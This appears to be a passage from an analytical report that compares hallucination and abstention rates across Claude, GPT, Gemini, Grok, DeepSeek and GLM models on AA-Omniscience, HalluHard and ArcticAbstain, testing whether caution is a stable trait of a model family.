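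Part of this gap exists because Haiku knew less. Opus 4.1 abstained or gave a partly correct answer on 52% of the questions it did not get right. If Haiku had done so at the same rate, its combined figure would have been 44% of all questions instead of 62%. The remaining 18 points come from how the two models handled questions they could not answer.

Even that does not prove that Haiku has a higher threshold for answering, since a model with less knowledge may abstain more under the same rule. But a lack of knowledge does not guarantee abstention. Jackson and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate as Haiku but hallucinated more. They also found that among open-weight models, larger ones had more knowledge but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

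A year earlier, Claude 3 Haiku had also guessed much less than Claude 3 Opus on SimpleQA, but the smaller of the two Claude 4 models had no such advantage on SimpleQA Verified.

### What the domain scores reveal about caution

The leading model varied by domain. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model based on the subject they need it for.

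This is sensible advice, but it does not mean that the models' caution varies by subject. If *A* is a model's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then:

Index / 100 = A − h(1 − A)

A model can therefore lead a domain by knowing more, by guessing less, or both. If two models have a hallucination rate of 50% in every subject, but one knows more about law and the other more about health, the first will score higher in law and the second in health.

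| | Law: correct | Law: wrong | Law: index | Health: correct | Health: wrong | Health: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 40% | 30% | 10 | 30% | 35% | −5 |
| Model G | 30% | 35% | −5 | 40% | 30% | 10 |

The leader changes from law to health even though neither model becomes more or less cautious. Two models can also have the same index but differ in caution. A model with 20% correct and 10% wrong answers has an index of 10, the same as Model F in law, but its hallucination rate is only 12.5%.

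Solving the equation for *h* in each domain requires both accuracy and the index, but Artificial Analysis publishes only the index by domain. The paper shows it in a chart colored from the best model in each domain to the worst. On the benchmark's web page, Jackson and colleagues also compare models by programming language, but only on the index. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for a revised question set from October 2026, also breaks down only the index.

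Researchers could calculate the missing rates from the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. Jackson and colleagues warn that this set is too small for reliable results by domain, with only about 100 questions per domain on average. If a model misses 60 of a domain's 100 questions and has a hallucination rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 13 points. That is too wide to separate Opus 4.1 from Llama 3.1 405B, but narrow enough to show whether the 55-point gap between Haiku and GPT-5 disappears in any domain.

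Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses AA-Omniscience, but as one of 38 tasks for testing whether models' ratings of their own effort, ability and confidence predict their failures.

The overall rates still limit how much the order of two models could vary from domain to domain. Suppose that each domain accounts for an equal share of the questions each model missed, so that Haiku's domain rates average 26% and GPT-5's average 81%. GPT-5 could have the lower rate in at most two of the six domains. If it had the lower rate in three, its average could not reach 81% even with a rate of 100% in the other three. Even two reversals would require Haiku's rate to vary widely, for example from 60% in those two domains to 9% in the other four. Haiku therefore probably guessed less than GPT-5 in most subjects. For Opus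 4.1 and Grok 4, whose overall rates are only 16 points apart, the order could reverse in as many as five domains under the same assumption.

### Evidence on subjects from other tests

Other tests suggest that how often a model abstains can vary greatly by subject. In the joint exercise, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained much more often on music than on history, though gaps in its knowledge of music may explain the difference.

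Claude's reputation for abstaining holds better in some specialist fields than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on only 3.66% of questions in *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of knowledge and reasoning about Islamic law, compared with 31% in FACTS Parametric. Most of its abstentions on the legal test were on one type of task. The two tests differ in more than subject, but the model's abstention rate on FACTS Parametric was a poor predictor of its rate on the legal questions.

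Models can keep the same order across subjects even when their rates of answering change. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes an experiment on multiple-choice questions with the correct answer removed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong answer least often on all six benchmarks, but its rate ranged from 17% on a reading test to 54% on a medical test with images. Alibaba's Qwen models chose a wrong answer at least 90% of the time on every benchmark, so the contrast between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash held across subjects.

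*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared different developers' models in law, research, medicine and coding. Models had to answer open-ended questions in three-turn conversations and cite sources for their claims. In the first three domains, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source did not exist or did not support them. In coding, it is the share of responses that contained an invented package, function or similar error. The table gives the rates for four models without web search, in percent.

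| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |

Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience but the highest of these four models in every HalluHard domain. The other three models' rates were within 10 points of one another in each domain, and each model's rate was 26 to 40 points higher in research than in law.

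HalluHard's main test hardly measures abstention, so these figures do not show that Haiku stopped abstaining. In the three domains with citations, the software collects claims to check but skips expressions of uncertainty, so a model gets no direct credit for admitting that it does not know something. The results do show that a low hallucination rate on short questions does not guarantee accuracy in long answers with citations.

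Fan and colleagues tested abstention separately, with 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science. They found that abstention did not clearly depend on the domain. It depended more on whether the subject of the question existed. Models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers, but often guessed about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained traces of an obscure item, which would give a model some chance of guessing correctly.

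The comparison is cleanest for the arts and research, where real and invented items shared the same question templates. The questions on the other three subjects mixed obscure facts with invented ones. With only 50 questions per category, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences between domains.

Abstention also varied within model families. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with it.

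A model family can also share a tendency to abstain on one subject. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models all tended to decline when asked to supply facts about lotteries. Google's models differed from one another when asked to supply facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined some questions, apparently depending on their difficulty, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never declined. None of the models declined when asked to check a stated fact.

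## One year of AA-Omniscience: abstention across model versions

AA-Omniscience offers better evidence on whether a model family's tendency to abstain persists in its next release, which results from a single month can't show. This is because Artificial Analysis has tested new models on it since November 2025 and used the same 6,000 questions until it revised the benchmark in October 2026.

The table covers six model families, including those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Most of the figures come from the benchmark's web page, where Jackson and colleagues publish new results. The words in brackets are the developers' names for how much a model reasons before it answers, and "xhigh" and "max" are the highest levels. All figures are percentages, and an asterisk marks figures from the revised questions.

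| Model | Figures from | Correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | 39 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | March 2026 | 56 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | November 2026* | at most 49 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026* | about 59 | 11 |
| Grok 3 | March 2026 | 28 | 85 |
| Grok 4 | March 2026 | 41 | 64 |
| Grok 4.20, first release | April 2026 | at most 35 | 22 |
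| Grok 4.20, second release | April 2026 | at most 32 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | March 2026 | 17 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | March 2026 | 32 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 46 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | March 2026 | 46 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | March 2026 | 40 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | April 2026 | about 46 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | August 2026 | 61 | about 62 |
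| Claude Fable 5 (max) | August 2026 | 65 | about 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67 | about 73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | November 2026* | at most 66 | at most 57 |
| o3 | March 2026 | 38 | 87 |
| GPT-5 (high) | March 2026 | 41 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | March 2026 | 38 | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | March 2026 | 44 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | September 2026 | at most 59 | 92 |
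| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | at most 63 | 51 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | March 2026 | 31 | 90 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | March 2026 | 31 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | March 2026 | 29 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | March 2026 | 33 | 82 |
| GLM-4.6 | March 2026 | 27 | 95 |
| GLM-4.7 | March 2026 | 29 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | March 2026 | 27 | 34 |

The entries marked "about" are calculated from other published figures. Subtracting the index from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. In September, for example, Jackson and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, so it gave wrong answers to 24% of all questions. Dividing that by the 33% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 73%. Rounding makes such rates uncertain by about 4 points. The "at most" entries are inferred from a model's absence from the top three on the index or on accuracy.

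Small differences in the table mean little, because the reported rate for the same model can change by a few points. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro when Google released it, and by March the figure was 91%. GPT-5's rate moved from 81% to 82% over the same period.

In March, the benchmark's web page listed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with hallucination rates of 0%, which is almost certainly an error. Opus 4.1 had answered 36% of the questions correctly at launch, so without any wrong answers its index would have been 36, higher than the 33 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the same page ranked first. Neither Opus model appeared in the full lists of results, so the zeros probably stand for missing data. The table uses the launch figures for Opus 4.1 instead.

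### More abstention or more knowledge?

The next table splits all questions into three outcomes, as percentages of the total, to show whether a new version abstained more or knew more. It covers some of the larger changes.

| Change | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 39 → 56 | 53 → 40 | 8 → 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 55 | 40 → 22 | 4 → 22 |
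| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 29 → 27 | 64 → 25 | 7 → 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 46 → 46 | 33 → 20 | 21 → 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 | 46 → 61 | 20 → 24 | 35 → 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 41 → 38 | 49 → 32 | 11 → 30 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38 → 44 | 32 → 45 | 30 → 11 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 44 → 57 | 45 → 37 | 11 → 6 |

Google's models show both kinds of change, one after the other. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the index in November 2025 with a score of 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader. Its lead came from knowledge, since it guessed at least as readily as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors, because factual recall rises with size.

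The hallucination rate fell by 38 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, or by 41 points based on the March figures. Accuracy hardly changed. The share of questions the model answered wrongly fell by 18 points, and the share on which it abstained or gave a partly correct answer rose by the same amount.

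This also suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained mostly on questions it would have answered incorrectly. If the two models had the same knowledge, abstaining more often at random would have removed many correct answers. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point, so the additional abstentions must have been mostly on questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong. It is also possible that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more knowledge and abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. GLM-5 changed even more, with a rate 56 points below that of GLM-4.7, while its accuracy was only 2 points lower.

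Grok's change appears to have come with a larger loss of correct answers. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported the two lowest hallucination rates on the benchmark for two releases of Grok 4.20, at 22% and 17%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. But neither release was among the top three on the index, where third place scored 20. The second release therefore answered at most 32% of the questions correctly, at least 9 points fewer than Grok 4, and it abstained or gave a partly correct answer on at least 55%. Either it could answer fewer questions correctly than Grok 4, or it abstained on many that it would have answered correctly.

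Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1 abstained much more than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 abstained about as often as GPT-5. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) also reports that it had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's index was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, mostly because of greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination.

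GPT-6 Astra reversed the direction again. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. Because Astra missed at least 37% of the questions, its share of wrong answers was at least 18 points below Sol's. Higher accuracy accounts for at most 4 of those points, so most of the drop came from abstaining more often.

The change from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 is harder to interpret. The hallucination rate rose from 36% to about 62%, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by only 4 points, because Opus 5 answered 15 points more of them correctly. Excluding partly correct answers, about 30% of Opus 4.7's answers and 28% of Opus 5's were wrong, so a user would have found them about equally reliable. Opus 5 guessed more often on the questions it did not get right, but there were fewer of these questions, and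 they were probably different ones, so the higher rate does not prove that its confidence threshold was lower.

### The October 2026 revision

The figures for Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from AA-Omniscience v1.1, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores on this version directly with those on the earlier one. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the changes. The new version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with the 600 it had made public. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the responses, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash graded them at launch.

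Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and abstains on 200. Its accuracy is 60%, its index is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the tester drops 300 questions that the model answered correctly, accuracy falls to 43% and the index to 14. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The revision should therefore distort accuracy more than hallucination rates, though new questions and a new grader could change both.

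Figures for two models from before and after the revision suggest that it had little effect on hallucination rates. Cohere's Command A+ had a rate of 14% in August, according to Jackson and colleagues, and the same rate on the new questions in November, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1's rate went from about 73% to about 69%, a difference that rounding could explain. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on v1.1, although Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46.

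Two models are a weak basis for comparing the versions, but the change in Gemini is much larger than either of these differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50% on the old questions, and Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had rates of 4% and 11% on the new ones. Carbon's score of 54, the highest of any model, implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly, got about 5% wrong and abstained or was partly correct on the remaining 37%.

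Argon was even more cautious and less useful. Its score was at most 46, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on about half or more. The two models, from the same generation of one family, both had very low hallucination rates but differed considerably in how often they gave no full answer.

The choice of questions within v1.1 seems to matter little for the overall ranking. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions. The average difference was 0.2 points.

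### The effect of reasoning effort

Most developers let users choose how much a model reasons, and this setting can change the hallucination rate as much as a new version does. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the same models at different settings, as of March 2026.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Medium | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 80 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88 | 42 | 54 |
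| GPT-5.1 | 90 | – | 51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61 | 61 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | – | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | – | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | – | 46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 66 | – | 95 |

Whether GPT-5.2 was more cautious than GPT-5.1 depends on the reasoning setting. At the highest settings, GPT-5.2's abstention rate was 28 points higher. Without reasoning, it was 29 points lower, although both models answered 29% of the questions correctly.

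GPT-5.2 also shows how more reasoning can raise the rate. Between the medium and highest reasoning settings, its correct answers rose from 38% to 44% of all questions and its wrong answers from 38% to 45%, while the remainder fell from 25% to 11%. The extra reasoning led it to answer questions it would otherwise have left open, and it got about half of them wrong. On balance, such guesses neither gain nor lose points on this benchmark.

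Claude models responded more uniformly to reasoning. Jackson and colleagues list seven with and without it, and six had lower rates with it, by 3 to 20 points. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate was about 25% either way. All four DeepSeek models listed with both settings also had lower rates with reasoning, by 3 to 13 points. (On HalluHard's short questions, however, DeepSeek models tended to abstain less when they reasoned.) How a model responds to reasoning may therefore be a more stable feature of some families than their overall level of caution.

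OpenAI's highest effort setting changed from "high" for GPT-5.1 to "xhigh" for GPT-5.2 and "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the increase in these models' rates may come from additional reasoning. The effort setting cannot explain the drop from Sol to Astra, since Artificial Analysis tested both at "max".

### What could have caused the shifts

None of these measurements shows whether a developer meant to make its model abstain more. For example, Artificial Analysis attributes Astra's higher index mainly to its lower hallucination rate but does not say what OpenAI changed. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost exactly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, so Google probably changed how the model uses its knowledge, perhaps late in training, more than it changed the knowledge itself.

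Developers also have a reason to aim for low hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience counts toward the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely watched overall ranking of models. In the current version of the index, accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that lowered its hallucination rate from 91% to 50% would gain about 2 points from that alone. For comparison, GPT-5.5 took first place on an earlier version in April 2026 with a lead of 3 points.

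But a stated aim does not guarantee a lower hallucination rate. Claude Opus 4.5's system card says Anthropic aims to train models to recognize the limits of their knowledge, yet the model had a hallucination rate of 60% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 48% for Opus 4.1. The rate also rose from about 63% for Claude Fable 5 to about 73% for Fable 5.1. This increase is more than rounding can explain and matches Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis tested the Fable models with a "fallback" (Claude Opus 4.8 for Fable 5), so another model may have supplied some of their answers.

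### Differences within and between families

The first table gives an exact or approximate hallucination rate for 33 of its 34 models. The rates span 87 percentage points within Gemini, 68 within Grok, 61 within GLM, 47 within Claude, 41 within GPT (counting o3) and 10 within DeepSeek. The six family averages span 37 points, from 47% for Grok to 84% for DeepSeek. In every family except DeepSeek, then, the rates span a wider range than the family averages do.

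Model family accounts for 29% of the variance, while random family names would account for 16% on average. This share is low, but the three families that the usual claim concerns show a stronger pattern. The next table groups the models in these families by release year.

| Models released in | Claude average | GPT average | Gemini average | Family share of variance | Share with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
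| 2025 | 45% | 75% | 89% | 69% | 22% |
| 2026 | 57% | 76% | 22% | 60% | 18% |
| Both years | 52% | 76% | 49% | 22% | 10% |

A model's developer was a useful guide to its hallucination rate within each year but a poor one across both years combined, because Gemini went from the highest average of the three to the lowest. Predicting Gemini 4's rate from the 2025 Gemini models would have given a figure that was much too high. These calculations rest on only 10 models from 2025 and 12 from 2026, and the two Gemini 4 results come from the revised questions.

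Claude's average rate was lower than GPT's in both years, but the gap narrowed from 30 to about 20 points, and some GPT models had lower rates than Claude models from the same period. In November 2025, the rate was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. By April 2026, Claude's rate was much lower, at 36% for Opus 4.7 compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. In September, GPT's rate was lower again, at 51% for GPT-6 Astra compared with about 73% for Claude Fable 5.1.

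On AA-Omniscience, the rate fell steadily across Claude's smaller models, from 78% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but not across the larger Opus models. Claude 3 Haiku's result conflicts sharply with SimpleQA, where its rate was only 21% and GPT-4o's was 98%. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-4o had a rate of 59% in its August 2024 release and 38% in its November release, so both guessed less than Claude 3 Haiku. The instruction that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer may explain why GPT-4o abstained more on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA, but it can't explain why Claude 3 Haiku abstained less.

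DeepSeek is the only one of the six families whose rates stayed similar throughout. Eight of its models, tested at 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting, all had rates between 73% and 93%. However, the newest of these is V3.2, from late 2025. GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 also looked consistently inclined to guess until GLM-5 appeared, and the Gemini models had nearly identical rates on FACTS Parametric shortly before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Similar rates across several versions are therefore weak evidence about the next version's rate.

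## ArcticAbstain: three families on one scientific test

The hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience suggest how readily a model guesses, but not whether it abstains on the right questions. ArcticAbstain, a benchmark that Wilcox and colleagues published in October 2026, gives evidence on both. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answer every question twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once without it.

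### How the test works

The 194 questions come from ArcticQA, a dataset about findings from Arctic research. Wilcox and colleagues started with 84,829 papers from a keyword search and narrowed them to 4,420 candidates. For each eligible paper, one language model identified the main finding, and another wrote a question with that finding as its answer. A further model then tried to answer the question from the paper's evidence without seeing the proposed answer, and a separate check compared the two answers.

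Language models also wrote the incorrect options, for example by changing a number or the direction of a trend. An incorrect option was kept only if evidence in the paper contradicted it, because a statement the paper never mentions can still be true.

The "answer-present" version of each question offers the correct answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The "answer-absent" version replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining is the only right response. Each of the eight models answered both versions of all 194 questions three times at high reasoning effort, for a total of 9,312 responses.

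| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer absent | Change in points (95% interval) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 (−0.1 to 5.4) | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 (0.6 to 7.4) | 0.187 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 (5.7 to 16.1) | 0.0008 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 (0.9 to 11.6) | 0.187 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 (−1.7 to 6.9) | 0.331 |
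| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 (0.3 to 3.3) | 0.198 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 (0.3 to 4.0) | 0.198 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 (5.7 to 16.6) | 0.0011 |

### How much the family name explains

With the correct answer present, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, the Gemini models on about 6% and OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models on almost none. These seven models fit the usual claim about the families, but the eighth, OpenAI's Astra, abstained most often. Because the three OpenAI models differ so much, Wilcox and colleagues conclude that family membership alone does not characterize how a model abstains.

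ArcticAbstain does not calculate the family share of variance, the fraction of the variation that lies between families. The calculation below is this report's own and uses the paper's eight answer-present rates.

| | All eight models | Without Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 25.19 | 19.79 |
| Gemini | 2 × (6.20 − 25.19)² = 721 | 2 × (6.20 − 19.79)² = 369 |
| Claude | 3 × (41.97 − 25.19)² = 845 | 3 × (41.97 − 19.79)² = 1,476 |
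| GPT | 3 × (21.07 − 25.19)² = 51 | 2 × (0.10 − 19.79)² = 775 |
| Between-family sum of squares | 1,617 | 2,620 |
| Total sum of squares | 4,332 | 2,698 |
| Family share of variance | 37% | 97% |
| Average share with random labels | 29% | 33% |

Including one model, Astra, reduces the family share from 97% to 37%, which is not far above what random labels would give. Of the 280 ways to sort the eight models into two groups of three and one of two, 83 (30%) give a share at least as high as the real families do. Without Astra, none of the 105 ways to sort the remaining seven models into groups of the same sizes as the real families gives a higher share than the real one.

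Leaving Astra out helps find the source of the variation, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of how much families matter, since the only reason to exclude it is its result. Astra could also be treated as a new family, which would raise the share to 98%, but a family trait that holds only until the next generation is of little use for predicting that generation's behavior.

The choice of models also matters because GPT, the only family with inconsistent results, is also the only one whose models span a change of generation. The Claude models all belong to the same numbered generation, and the two Gemini models are neighboring versions of Flash.

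### From GPT-5.6 to Astra

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced two models from the same series in June: Sol, the flagship, and Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work. Despite this difference, their abstention rates on ArcticAbstain were almost identical. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of Astra, mentions work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but not which of these, if any, made the model more likely to abstain.

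Other tests suggest that the change is real and not specific to Arctic science. On AA-Omniscience, Astra's hallucination rate was far lower than Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations that users had flagged for errors, although a model can also make fewer errors by knowing more. OpenAI also tested the models on tasks that would normally require a web search, but with the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra.

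Four of the eight models also have AA-Omniscience results on the same set of questions, and they rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Their AA-Omniscience hallucination rates, from least to most inclined to guess, were 51% for Astra, about 62% for Claude Opus 5, about 73% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 92% for Sol. On ArcticAbstain, the same four abstained on 63%, 41%, 36% and 0.2% of answer-present questions. The gap between the two Claude models could be chance, but Astra abstaining more than both and Sol less than both is not. For these models, knowing the exact version would have allowed a good guess about the other benchmark, but knowing only that a model came from OpenAI would not.

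### Do models abstain because the answer is missing?

A model that detected when the correct answer was missing would abstain much more often in the answer-absent version. All eight models abstained more in that version, but only by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, with an average of about 5. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, abstained on about half of the questions in both versions.

Wilcox and colleagues tested whether each change could be due to chance by randomly reversing the difference between the two versions of individual questions and checking how often this produced a change as large as the real one. They then corrected for running eight tests, which makes a false positive more likely. After this, only the changes for Fable 5.1 and Astra were significant. The other six models may also have responded slightly, since all eight changes were in the same direction, but the test was too small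 to establish this for each model.

Because every question has both versions, the abstention rates also give a sensitivity (d′) and a criterion for each model. A d′ of zero means that a model can't tell the two versions apart, and the Claude and Gemini models and Astra score between about 0.06 and 0.31. Abstention is counted as the hit, so a positive criterion means a lean toward answering. The criterion ranges from 1.46 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.49 for Astra. These six models therefore differ much more in their threshold for abstaining than in their ability to notice that an answer is missing.

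Sol and Terra have higher d′ values, roughly 0.8 and 1.0, but these rest on so few abstentions that a few different responses would change them considerably. In about 582 responses to each version, Sol abstained once when the answer was present and 12 times when it was absent. Terra abstained 0 and 9 times.

Family names explain even less about this response than about the overall rates. They account for 12% of the variance in the eight changes, less than the 29% expected from random labels.

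The changes are small partly because a model can recognize that the correct answer is missing only if it can identify what that answer should be. The questions concern specific findings in individual papers, so abstaining may be the honest response to both versions. The benchmark counts an abstention as false whenever the correct option is present, even though the model may have been unable to identify it.

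But ignorance doesn't fully explain why Sol rarely abstained. It answered about 58% of questions correctly when the correct answer was among the options. If it guessed randomly among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 44% of the answers. Yet when the correct answer was missing, it abstained on only 2% of questions.

### What Astra's accuracy shows

Astra was also the most accurate model when it answered. Across both versions of the questions, 54.0% of its answers were correct, compared with 26.1% to 37.9% for the other models. These figures look low because every answer to an answer-absent question is wrong, so a model that never abstained could score at most 50%.

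Accuracy on questions where the correct answer is present is easier to interpret, and it can be estimated by combining the published figures. The next table gives the estimates per 100 such questions for four of the models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 19 | 36 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 38 | 6 | 59% |
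| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 58% |

Astra's 92% accuracy on the questions it answered is strong evidence that it tended to answer the ones it could get right. If it had abstained at random, its accuracy would have been the same as if it had answered every question, and it is unlikely that it could have answered 92% of questions about such obscure findings correctly. Compared with Sol, it gave 39 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 24 fewer correct ones. Astra was 4 points more accurate than Sol on AA-Omniscience, so it probably has at least as much knowledge, and many of its abstentions were likely on questions it could have answered correctly.

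The other models also answered many of the harder questions that Astra may have skipped, so the figure does not show that Astra knows more about the Arctic than they do. Wilcox and colleagues did not test whether the differences in accuracy between models were statistically significant.

It also doesn't show that Astra checks whether any option is correct. When the correct answer was missing, Astra still chose a wrong option on 26 of every 100 questions. Suppose it answered all 26 in the version that included the correct answer. It got only about 3 of every 100 questions wrong in that version, so it must have answered at least 23 of the 26 correctly. Astra would therefore have switched to a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on about two-thirds of the questions it got right when the correct answer was available.

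Two of the benchmark's combined scores also reward frequent abstention. One is the share of responses that either answer correctly or abstain when no answer is correct. A model that always abstained would score 50%. Astra scored 54.1%, and the other seven models scored below 50%. The other is an F1 score that combines the precision and recall of abstentions. A model that always abstained would score 0.667, higher than any model tested. Astra came closest, at 0.618.

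### How far the results depend on the format

Wilcox and colleagues used a single prompt, and results from other tests suggest that a different one could have changed the rates substantially. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, abstained on only 10% of the answer-absent questions in ArcticAbstain. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, the same model chose "none of these" on about 90% of reading questions whose correct answer was missing, and on 18% of those whose answer was present. That test included the passage, which makes a missing answer much easier to notice. The wording may matter too, because "none of these" is a claim that the listed options are wrong, and a model can abstain without making that claim.

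Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 79.3% of the questions, GPT-5 on 88.4% and Gemini 3.0 Flash on 90.1%. Sonnet 5 had abstained far more than the Gemini models on ArcticAbstain, so the order of these two families is reversed here, although the two tests used different Gemini versions. A model can also work out the answer to a mathematics question and compare it with the options, which is rarely possible with a finding from an Arctic field study.

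The instruction made a large difference. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had consistently answered correctly in their original form, it chose an invalid option 9.1% of the time with the explicit instruction and 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect.

Offering an option to abstain may also encourage models to use it. *Knowing When to Abstain* found that adding this option increased abstention on medical multiple-choice questions far more than altering the questions did. But in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, three models abstained on at most 7.4% of four-option questions when "Unknown" was added, though it had a large effect on true-or-false questions. Neither result explains why Astra chose the option so often and Sol almost never did, since the two models received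 the same prompt.

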